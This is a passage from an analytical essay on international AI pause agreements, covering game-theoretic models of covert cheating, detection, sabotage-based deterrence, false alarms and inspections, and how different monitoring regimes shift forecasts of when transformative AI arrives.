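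Allison and Herzog's nuclear model assumes that weak detection leads to more attempts, partly because each state fears that its rivals are already seeking a bomb. This effect makes no difference in the slowest scenario, but in the middle one it raises the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years from 0.26 to 0.36. A large early investment in detection cuts that to 0.13. In the fastest scenario, the same investment only cuts the number from 1.44 to 0.90. Allison and Herzog find that reducing states' motives and access to technology does more good than detection once proliferators' technology doubles faster than about every eight months. These results depend on the assumed effect of weak detection, so they illustrate deterrence but are not evidence for it.

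### What governments believe about superintelligence

Suppose a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others permanently, and that a failed attempt would bring a fixed penalty such as sanctions. If it values success at 19 times the penalty, the chance of detection must exceed 95% to deter it from cheating. If it values success at 99 times the penalty, the chance must exceed 99%. Monitors are unlikely to detect a hidden site that reliably.

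The threshold rises less if the penalty is a race that the cheat might still win. If the value of control in Gan's payoffs increases from 4 to 20, the threshold rises from 32% to 62%, and no value takes it above 70%. A bigger prize also means that a caught cheat loses more by risking its own half in a dangerous race.

A belief that superintelligence would be uncontrollable has the opposite effect. If the cheater in Gan's example estimated the risk of catastrophe from its own secret advance at 30% instead of 20%, the threshold would fall to 12%. If it estimated that risk at more than 34%, cheating would be worse than keeping the agreement even if nobody could detect it.

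*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a government that believes superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage also has good reason to believe that building it risks losing control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's capabilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and the risk of losing control is in theory highest when growth is very fast. The paper takes no position on how high that risk is. It concludes that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does.

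In a trust dilemma, monitoring only has to reassure each government that the other is probably holding back. Suppose each government scores mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If x is the chance that the other side is racing, holding back is worth 4(1 − x) and racing is worth 3(1 − x) + 2x, so holding back is better as long as x is below one third. Monitoring would only need to keep each government's estimate of x below one third, which would not require catching nearly every project.

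However, the two governments may not share these beliefs. A government that trusts its own methods of control still faces a prisoner's dilemma and is also the most likely to start a covert project.

### Would frightened governments cheat?

Readers of Plan A disagreed about this in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. One commenter thought that if there were enough political will for the plan, neither the United States nor China would want a covert project, because both would be afraid of AI. The commenter also thought it more than 70% likely that espionage would uncover such a project, and that other countries would then very likely bomb it. The commenter was arguing for dismantling the chip industry, and expected governments that had destroyed their own chipmaking machines to take violations very seriously.

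Another commenter disputed the game theory, arguing that each country can always gain power over the other by building AI somewhat more capable than would be best for both. If governments were more afraid, they would agree on a lower cap but still have a reason to exceed it. Someone answered that countries sometimes keep commitments out of honour. The critic accepted this but said that honour is a different reason from fear. Fear determines where governments set the cap, but whether they keep to it depends on honour and transparency.

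The critic is right that a government can be afraid enough to sign an agreement but not afraid enough to keep it when unobserved. With Gan's payoffs, ignoring the cost of monitoring, a government would prefer a mutual pause even if a race added no danger, because pausing saves money. But if it could cheat without being detected, it would do so unless it put the risk of its own advance above 34%. Another commenter similarly argued that if a very efficient algorithm for superintelligence were discovered, both governments would need to be much more convinced of the danger to refrain from using it secretly than to sign a deal.

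The risk of a penalty can still deter a country that would gain from slightly exceeding the cap. If the gain is worth a twentieth of the penalty, a 5% chance of being caught is enough. But governments may doubt that such a large penalty would be imposed. A country is unlikely to bomb a data centre or abandon the agreement over a model that is slightly too capable, so small violations need smaller penalties that governments would be willing to impose.

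If the 70% estimate is right, monitoring would deter a cheat that stood to gain less than 2.3 times what it stood to lose. The loss could be large enough to deter cheating if detection reliably led to bombing. However, the estimate is one commenter's guess and assumes unusually determined governments.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government can threaten to resume its own AI work if it catches another country cheating, but this threat fails if everyone knows that a race would be too dangerous. With Gan's payoffs, a country that discovered cheating would do better to stay paused if a race carried more than a 53% risk of catastrophe. A cheat that knew this would not fear detection, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. In the takeoff scenario, where the risk is 80%, the threat is not credible for the first 6.1 months of the pause, and Gan's agreement then works only until month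 10.4.

Countries can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project instead of joining a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country would not try to build a destabilising AI because it would expect rivals to disable the project if it seemed close to succeeding. The paper describes MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between major powers, and says it isn't advocating attacks. It notes that states already have some means of sabotage, such as cyberattacks.

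*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how threatened sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. According to the paper, stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. For a covert project, the probabilities of detection and successful sabotage multiply. If monitors have a 60% chance of finding the project in time and sabotage then has a 70% chance of stopping it, the project has a 42% chance of failing. That deters only a government whose gain from success is less than about 0.7 times its loss from failure. To raise the chance of failure to 80%, detection and sabotage would each have to work about 89% of the time.

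*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this kind of deterrence may be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms could make a project too small to find or attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* partly answers this by saying that governments can increase both visibility and the capacity for sabotage. But the threat of sabotage also gives a project's organisers another reason to spread out or bury their equipment.

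*Against racing to AGI* also objects that MAIM works only if rivals already believe in it. A government that regards advanced AI as an ordinary commercial technology won't risk a war over someone else's data centre, so its threats won't be credible. That view may change as AI improves, but a government persuaded that superintelligence will be decisive will also see more to gain from building it.

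The most serious objection is that attacks could escalate. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed state might reasonably see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and strike first, expecting to contain the conflict. Conventional weapons and cyberattacks could make a strike more likely because they seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* replies that mutual assured destruction also rested on the counterintuitive idea that threats can prevent escalation, and that MAIM could prevent it too if carefully maintained. *Against racing to AGI* considers it unclear whether deterrence would increase the risk of nuclear escalation or of misaligned AI overall.

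The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence seems weak in one respect. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a government has to act before the AI exists, using evidence about a project that its rival denies, so it could easily attack a project that wasn't a violation.

### Restraint in exchange for technology

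Another way to deter a government from cheating is to give it something it would lose by doing so. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, analyses two countries, a leader and a laggard, that decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. Research sometimes produces a discovery, and any discovery might be transformative AI. Research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both countries.

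In the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race. Under the deal, the laggard gets better technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both have fewer accidents.

Whether the bargain holds depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one numerical example, it works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more, the leader isn't worried enough to share. If losing the race does less harm in this example, no gap works, because the leader would rather race than share. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of cooperation easier. When ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a wide gap is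 enough, because a laggard that far behind has little reason to race.

The bargain can hold without verification. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology, and only an accident would expose it. The laggard still prefers to comply in some cases, for instance when transformative AI is probably far off or accidents are very likely or very harmful. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. This works when discoveries are neither too frequent nor too rare, bring moderate benefits, and are each unlikely to produce transformative AI. However, an unlucky leader may have nothing to share when the date arrives. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so the bargain can collapse even if neither side cheated.

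Each version removes the monitoring of only one country, so the result doesn't show that an agreement would survive if neither could observe the other. Paying the laggard cash can't always replace sharing technology with it. A laggard that receives only cash falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay. If the laggard expects this, it starts racing earlier, and the deal may never begin. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race.

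Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have. The evidence on the effect of sharing civilian technology is mixed. Some studies they cite find that states receiving civilian help are more likely to pursue a bomb, although one of these also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

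The bargain restrains only the laggard. It discourages a hidden rival project but doesn't delay the leader's open one, which limits its effect on when transformative AI arrives. Under a mutual slowdown such as Plan A, sharing methods could still give a potential cheat something to lose, but it would also help the cheat catch up faster.

### False alarms

Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance that a country is cheating, and that monitors detect cheating 60% of the time and raise a false alarm in 5% of honest years. Over 1,000 years, monitors would raise 60 true alarms in the 100 years with cheating and 45 false alarms in the other 900, so 57% of alarms would be true.

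That share depends on how common cheating is:

| Chance of cheating in a year | Chance of an alarm in a year | Chance that an alarm is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 16% | 75% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 57% |
| 2% | 6.1% | 20% |

If monitoring deters cheating so well that the yearly chance of it drops from 10% to 2%, four out of five alarms will be false. Officials may then learn to ignore alarms, which would make cheating less risky again.

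More sensitive monitoring doesn't necessarily help. If reacting to weaker evidence raised the detection rate from 60% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 15%, only 37% of alarms would be true at the original rate of cheating.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a country that might be punished anyway has less reason to stay honest. If f is the chance that an honest country suffers the penalty by mistake, the threshold becomes

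q > (G + f × P) / (G + P).

If an honest country has a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, its chance of at least one over ten years is 40%. If every false alarm led to punishment, the threshold for a government whose G is four times P would rise from 80% to 88%. Gan's model leaves out false alarms, so its 32% is too low for any real system that produces them.

### Alarms that set off a race

Suppose that any alarm ends the agreement and starts a race that produces transformative AI three years later. An alarm in the first seven years would then lead to transformative AI within ten. If the same invented rates apply and each year is independent, false alarms alone would create a 30% chance of transformative AI within ten years, even if both countries were completely honest. With a 10% chance of cheating each year, true and false alarms together would raise that chance to 54%.

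Without monitoring, a covert project that needed ten years could finish within a ten-year period only if it began on the first day. This comparison understates the benefit of monitoring, because more governments would cheat if nobody was looking, and their projects would eventually finish. Still, a good detection system combined with a rule to race after every alarm could make transformative AI arrive sooner.

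Requiring a second independent check of the same quality would cut the 30% risk of a false alarm for honest countries to under 2%, but it would also cut the yearly chance of detecting cheating from 60% to 36% and slow the response. Governments could reduce the harm from false alarms with fewer drawbacks by responding in stages, for example by demanding an inspection before resuming any AI work themselves.

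In a trust dilemma, the effect of monitoring depends on how suspicious governments were to begin with. Take the earlier payoffs, with which a government races once it thinks the other side is more than one third likely to be racing:

| Initial suspicion | Without monitoring | After a year with no alarm | After an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Holds back | 4%, holds back | 57%, races |
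| 40% | Races | 22%, holds back | 89%, races |

If suspicion starts at 40%, monitoring lets the government hold back in the 73% of years that pass without an alarm. If suspicion starts at 10%, the government would have held back anyway, so monitoring changes its decision only when an alarm leads it to start a race. The example leaves out deterrence, which might be what keeps suspicion at 10%, but it still suggests that trusting governments should demand stronger evidence before they act.

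An alarm could also lead to an attack, and governments have gone to war over weapons that turned out not to exist, as in Iraq in 2003.

### What inspections reveal

Better inspections could reduce both missed projects and false alarms, but they expose secrets. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this problem explains why arms control is rare. The access that lets one state check another's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of inspectors who learn about a data centre's security systems while measuring its computing power. That knowledge could help a rival steal the models or sabotage the site.

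Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not this loss of security, which could outweigh the benefit of cooperating. On the first day of the pause, cooperation is worth 1.64 to each country, net of monitoring, while a race is worth 1.0. A country that valued its exposed secrets at more than the difference, 0.64, would refuse the agreement. By month 18, the difference is only 0.04.

Technical methods could reduce the exposure. Daley describes chips that use cryptography to prove how they have been used without disclosing the details of a training run. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* adds that some proposed hardware would work independently of the AI chips' design, so inspectors would need to know less about the chips. These methods mostly help with declared chips. Inspectors looking for hidden chips may have to enter military or intelligence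 sites, where a government has the most to protect.

Daley argues that solving one of these problems can make another worse. AI tools that help inspectors find violations also help them infer secrets from the same data. If governments restrict access to prevent this, they leave more uncertainty about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks.

Daley therefore considers a more modest arrangement: the two countries warn each other of large training runs but don't cap them. Both might want this if neither expected a small lead to last, but a leader that expected its advantage to become permanent would have no reason to accept even this much monitoring.

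## How monitoring regimes change the timeline distribution

If two countries only warn each other of large training runs, both stay free to build transformative AI openly. A cap on those runs takes that freedom away. Transformative AI then arrives when governments permit it, when a covert project succeeds, or when the agreement collapses and the resumed race produces it, whichever happens first.

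### Combining the three routes

If the routes were independent, the probability of arrival by a given date would be

1 − (1 − permitted) × (1 − covert) × (1 − collapse),

where each word stands for the chance that this route alone would have produced transformative AI by then. The collapse term includes the race as well as the collapse. An agreement that ends in year nine adds nothing to a ten-year forecast if the race afterwards takes two years.

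Take an invented agreement that permits nothing dangerous for ten years. Let the covert route have an 8% chance, which is what the two-clock model gave for a ten-year project at a detection hazard of 0.1, with a 20% chance that someone starts one. Let the collapse route have a 40% chance. By year ten the total is

1 − 1 × 0.92 × 0.60 = 45%.

Raising the detection hazard to 0.3 cuts the covert route's probability to 1%, but the total falls only to 41%. If better monitoring also lowers the collapse route's probability from 40% to 25%, the total drops to 26%. About four fifths of the combined reduction comes from making the agreement less likely to collapse, and the rest from stopping covert projects.

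Monitoring probably affects whether agreements collapse. A government that can't see what its rival is doing may leave because it suspects cheating, even when there is none. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, quotes a passage in which agreements become more stable once human lie detection works well, since a leader who refuses to prove innocence needs an excuse. But the review also notes that such tools will be weak when the deal has to start. Monitoring can also make collapse more likely, because alarms can end agreements. If the stricter monitoring in the example raised the collapse route from 40% to just over 44%, it would cancel the gain from catching cheats.

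So the routes aren't independent, but this has little effect on the total. With the covert route at 8% and the collapse route at 40%, the total must lie between 40% (if covert projects succeed only where a race would also have succeeded) and 48% (if the two never coincide), so the formula's 45% is at most five percentage points off. The dependence matters more when predicting the effect of a policy, because changing the monitoring can also change the 40%.

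A forecaster who assumes that covert projects would progress quickly must also assume a very fast race if the monitoring regime collapses. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a tiny hidden stock of chips could produce superintelligence in two years should expect the large declared projects to need only a few months.

### How long an agreement might last

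The collapse route depends on how long agreements survive. Astral Codex Ten compares the START nuclear treaties with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which "barely made it two years". In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 puts the life of the START treaties at thirty years. Two collapses in a combined 32 years give a collapse hazard of about 0.06 per year.

Both agreements are on that list because they ended. If we add the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, there are two collapses in 88 years, or 0.023 per year. (North Korea announced that it was leaving that treaty in 2003, but the treaty survived.) With a constant hazard, the chance that a collapse leads to transformative AI by year t is

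1 − exp(−collapse hazard × (t − length of the race)).

If the race takes eighteen months, the higher hazard gives a 40% probability by year ten and the lower one gives 18%. Three treaties are too few to show which hazard is closer to the truth, and an AI agreement may not behave like a nuclear one. Kokotajlo points out that advanced AI would be much more dangerous to the country that owns it than nuclear weapons are, which gives both sides a stronger reason to hold back. But a country that expects to control its AI has more to gain by leaving the agreement.

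The time needed to build the restricted technology after a treaty ends matters as much as how long the treaty lasts. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and Iran still had no bomb seven years later. AI companies that had stopped just short of a dangerous system would need much less time to finish it.

On how early a deal might break, a member of the AI Futures Project refers readers to probability estimates in a supplement on the deal's decline. The scenario needs the deal to last about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. According to a passage from the scenario quoted by hardlyworking1, the choice between Plan A and a complete shutdown ("Plan S") might depend on how optimistic one is about the future of a US-China deal and on one's view of the technical problem of making AI safe. Kokotajlo's main objection to a shutdown is that it probably wouldn't last, and that AI progress would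 then resume at full speed.

### Five regimes

The regimes under discussion range from spying on rivals to destroying the factories that make chips. They affect the inputs to the forecast in different ways:

| Regime | Hidden compute | Detection hazard | Leakage | Collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National intelligence and export controls | Unknown, since nobody declares chips | Depends on spies and satellites | High | No agreement to collapse |
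| Reciprocal warning without a cap | Little reason to hide chips | Slightly higher | High | Changes little, since nothing was capped |
| MIRI's halt | 10,000 to 500,000 H100e, shrinking | High if inspectors get full access | Low if the research ban holds | Race resumes from an old frontier |
| Plan A | 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e | High, and rising with better tools | High for published methods | Race resumes with far more compute, unless governments destroy it |
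| Dismantling the chip supply chain | Small, but a large share of what remains | High if governments are frightened enough | High unless governments also restrict research | Race waits for new factories |

The current regime is roughly national intelligence and export controls, which can slow a rival but don't stop anyone from building transformative AI openly. A government could also slow its own companies without an agreement. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half of it. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%, so a milestone three years away would take four to six years. He thinks China would gain only a little ground because it copies so much from American companies. In an interview on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, he said he may regret a scenario in which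 nothing important happens before the deal with China, since domestic rules could make one more likely.

Reciprocal warning also leaves the open race in place. It could delay transformative AI or bring it forward, because a warning might reassure a rival or provoke it to hurry. The main benefit may come later. If the warnings require both countries to keep chip records, fewer chips would be unaccounted for when a future cap began.

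MIRI's halt is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller runs freely. Some models already in use took more compute to train than the upper limit allows, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). People could keep using existing models. The limits are low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and governments could change them later.

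At 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100e reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that owners would not have to register, would need five years, although it could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. These limits constrain only declared chips. A covert project could pass the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days with 10,000 H100e, or in under 90 minutes with 500,000.

Those two numbers are the low and high ends of one MIRI researcher's guess at how many chips monitors would miss. The range is between 0.05% and 2.3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, close to Plan A's range of 0.1% to 1.4%. MIRI expects the number of missed chips to shrink as chips fail, but has found no good estimate of how fast they fail.

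The halt also has to cover more than two countries. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up with the present frontier in a couple of years, according to the draft agreement. A project in a country that never signed would be open, so searching for hidden sites would not stop it. When a reader asked about criminals, such as Latin American drug cartels buying up smuggled chips, MIRI called this a "non-trivial problem" but expected governments to crack down on smuggling, and noted that few people know how to build frontier AI.

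Plan A permits progress and tries to control its pace. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Regulators may still approve something dangerous, which Kokotajlo calls the team's greatest concern. In the formula, this risk means the permitted route has some chance of producing superintelligence before the planned date.

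Dismantling the chip supply chain would go furthest. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed that China and the American allies destroy a large part of the existing chips, chip factories, most advanced lithography machines and the equipment that makes those machines. They would also disperse the teams who know how to build them. The commenter expects that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

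### The shape of each forecast

For a comparison, suppose every agreement has a collapse hazard of 0.06 per year, and leave out covert projects for the moment. The race after a collapse takes three years under MIRI's halt (an invented figure), one month under Plan A (Kokotajlo's guess for the mid-2030s), and fifteen years after dismantling. Under Plan A, both governments permit superintelligence in year eleven. The forecast without a cap is also invented. The chance that superintelligence has arrived is then:

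| | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 60% | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| MIRI's halt | 11% | 34% | 64% | 80% |
| Plan A | 26% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Dismantling the chip supply chain | 0% | 0% | 26% | 59% |

Without a cap, the timeline distribution peaks early, though how early depends on the forecaster. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Larsen's median for superintelligence is 2030 and that his own is sooner. Other researchers expect it much later, and their distributions have a lower, wider peak. Reciprocal warning would leave the shape of these distributions almost unchanged.

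Under Plan A, the probability has a delayed peak around the planned date, with some spread over earlier dates because the plan could collapse. The 100% assumes governments keep to the schedule. If nobody solved the safety problem by 2040, the plan would let the pause continue, and the peak would move later or flatten into a tail. For transformative AI, the planned peak comes by the mid-2030s.

MIRI's halt produces a long tail with no planned peak. Dismantling produces a similar tail that starts about fifteen years after the agreement. If the hazard of collapse is constant, both curves approach 100%, so the probability of "never" is zero under either regime. It can be above zero only if the hazard falls as the agreement ages. For example, if the hazard starts at 0.06 and halves every ten years, it adds up to 0.87 over all future time, and 42% of agreements never collapse. A longer race moves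 the curve to the right but doesn't change that 42%.

For a temporary halt, "never" means that superintelligence doesn't arrive until governments allow it. The commenter who proposed dismantling the chip industry hopes for this, and argues that over a century the great powers might become as friendly as France and Germany are now, and could then restart AI development slowly.

Each curve assumes that governments adopt the regime it describes. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A's authors put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5% to 20%. If the alternative is no cap, weighting the curves by those odds lowers the chance of superintelligence by year ten from 80% to between 73% and 78%. Most of the difference between the regimes therefore disappears from a forecast that accounts for the chance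 of adoption.

### Compute that a collapse would release

The researcher Tom Davidson objects that Plan A builds up "dry tinder", large amounts of computing power that companies are barred from using for dangerous research unless the agreement collapses. Kokotajlo accepts the problem in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He says that if companies were one year from superintelligence in 2029, they might be only one month away by 2033.

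His guess is plausible for research done by AI. The scenario's stock of chips slightly more than doubles each year, so over four years it grows at least sixteenfold. If the number of human researchers stayed the same, sixteen times the chips would speed up research only fourfold under the square-root formula, and the year would shrink to three months. If AI systems do the research, more chips also mean more researchers, so research could go sixteen times as fast and the year would shrink to about three weeks.

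Such a short race also leaves gaps in the monitoring of declared data centres. Kokotajlo worries that if auditors came only once a month, a company could do forbidden work between visits. A month would be a twelfth of the time the company needed in 2029, but might be all the time it needed by 2033. He prefers that companies publish their research logs continuously, so that rivals and foreign governments could notice forbidden work at once.

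Plan A's safeguard is to let each country destroy the chips the other has added since the deal. Davidson doubts that this would deter anyone. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating, but a country that destroyed its rival's chips would lose its own in return. By then much of its economy would depend on them, so it might prefer to ignore the violation. Kokotajlo replies that destroying chips should badly hurt the country that does it, because governments would otherwise do it over ordinary trade disputes, and that they would still do it if they expected a rival to take over the world. He concedes that a moderately frightening project might go ahead, for instance if a new American president trusted a company's claim to have made superintelligence safe and other countries weren't sure enough to act.

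Shortening the race from eighteen months to one raises the chance that superintelligence arrives through a collapsed agreement by year ten only from 40% to 45%. On that calculation, Davidson's objection is mostly about how dangerous the arrival would be, since nobody could test much in a month, rather than its timing. But the calculation assumes that a collapsed agreement stays collapsed. If governments could repair half of all collapsed agreements within a year, and companies made no lasting progress in the meantime, the chance would fall from 40% to 23% with an eighteen-month race. It would stay at 45% with a one-month race, because superintelligence would arrive before anyone could repair the agreement.

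Davidson's alternative is to allow better software but stop building up chips. If the agreement collapsed, companies would then have to build data centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable plan, and gives several reasons for still preferring his own:

- Governments can destroy chips, but they can't make people forget an algorithm.
- New kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of the same kind.
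- The safest methods may be inefficient. If one needed ten times as much computing power, a world that kept adding chips could afford it within a year or two.

Covert projects provide another reason, since they can copy algorithms but not chips. With the covert route at 8% and the collapse route at 45%, the three-route formula gives a total of 49% for Plan A by year ten. Suppose that limiting chips lowers the collapse route to 23%, but that better algorithms let every covert project succeed. The covert route then rises to 20%, the assumed chance that anyone tries. The total falls to 38%, so limiting chips looks better even under this pessimistic assumption about cheating.

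If companies can keep improving their software, they may reach superintelligence on their existing chips without breaking any rule. An 18% chance of this by year ten would cancel the advantage. Davidson's version therefore also needs some limit on capability. Governments would have to enforce that limit on algorithms, which are harder to control than chips.

Compute could build up under MIRI's halt too. The draft requires new chips to be tracked into monitored data centres but doesn't stop factories from making them, and MIRI expects a strong legal market for chips that run existing models. If that market grew for ten years and the halt then collapsed, a large stock of chips would become available, although the algorithms would be older than under Plan A.

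### A hidden project in a world with few chips

Kokotajlo argues that declared progress protects against covert projects. Under Plan A, governments can adjust the pace of the declared projects to stay ahead of any hidden one. The declared projects shouldn't go too fast, because the hidden project is probably copying them. Under a complete shutdown, the declared projects make no progress, so a large enough hidden project would eventually pass them.

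A large declared stock of computing power makes a hidden project relatively small but doesn't slow it down. Comparing the two is therefore more useful for predicting who develops transformative AI first than for predicting when. If governments speed up declared work to stay ahead of a suspected cheat, transformative AI arrives sooner through permitted projects.

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a Plan A author gives an example of how 100,000 hidden GPUs might matter in a world without a chip industry. It is 2040, and talks on how to restart AI development are making no progress. A covert project is a few years from automating AI research and could have superintelligence a few years after that. The author doesn't think it is obvious whether this would happen.

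The commenter who proposed dismantling the industry thinks a world without chips would be safer even then, because other countries would see the hidden AI's owners building robots and factories and bomb them, unless the AI could invent a way to win without them. Under Plan A, the owners could divert a few percent of the capacity of the huge existing data centres and connect their AI to an economy already full of robots. On this view, dismantling the industry gives a hidden project's owners a larger lead, but they also need more time to use it. A forecast of transformative AI should include that extra time, though a forecast of superintelligence would not.

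Dismantling also makes direct detection more valuable. In the example, no race can succeed in the first fifteen years, so a covert project is the only route left. Cutting the probability of the covert route from 8% to 1% therefore cuts the total probability of transformative AI by year ten from 8% to 1%. When the collapse route was at 40%, the same improvement lowered the total by only four points.

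During a long halt, governments would also know less and less about what a hidden project could have achieved. MIRI discusses estimating this with a supervised "shadow" project, limited to as many chips as a hidden project might have. MIRI has mixed feelings about the idea because the shadow project might itself build something dangerous. The shadow project could also raise the chance that transformative AI comes from permitted work, and its results would be valuable to a hidden project.

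### Falling compute requirements

All the capped regimes get weaker as algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten argues that stopping algorithmic progress completely might take authoritarian-seeming measures or a general economic slowdown, and would prefer that governments get what they want from an agreement within a few decades.

MIRI's limits show how this would work. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10^28 FLOP with the software available when the agreement begins. That is an invented figure, 10,000 times the upper limit. As software improves, the requirement falls:

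| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Falls below 10^24 FLOP | Falls below 10^22 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1× | 97 years | 145 years |
| 1.5× | 23 years | 34 years |
| 3× | 8.4 years | 13 years |
| 10× | 4.0 years | 6.0 years |

Once the compute needed for a dangerous training run falls below 10^24 FLOP, the run is no longer banned outright, although inspectors still have to approve it. Once it falls below 10^22 FLOP, nobody has to report the run to them. Someone willing to break the rules could succeed between those dates. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s can do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, which would be enough after about ten years if the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year.

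Governments could lower the limits to keep up. At 3× a year, the upper limit would have to fall a hundredfold in 4.2 years, to the level below which training is currently unrestricted. The lower limit would have to fall too, and monitors would soon be trying to control work that fits on a few chips.

The draft agreement therefore also restricts research. The proposed chip controls would have blocked only around a third of the recent innovations in a study that MIRI cites, because the rest used less than 10^22 FLOP in their experiments. If all the innovations contributed equally, blocking a third would extend the 13 years in the table to about 19.

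To stop more algorithmic research, inspectors would check the code of every training run above 10^22 FLOP against a list of approved methods. This would prevent researchers from testing new algorithms at scale on monitored chips, but a covert project could still test them on its own chips.

Restricting people may help more. One MIRI researcher's self-described gut estimate is that if the top 500 AI researchers stopped doing frontier work, algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. That would lengthen the 13 years to about 38. Keeping track of 500 people is much easier than searching the world for small clusters. But restricting them slows progress only while they are essential. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, the 38 years could shrink back towards 13 or fewer.
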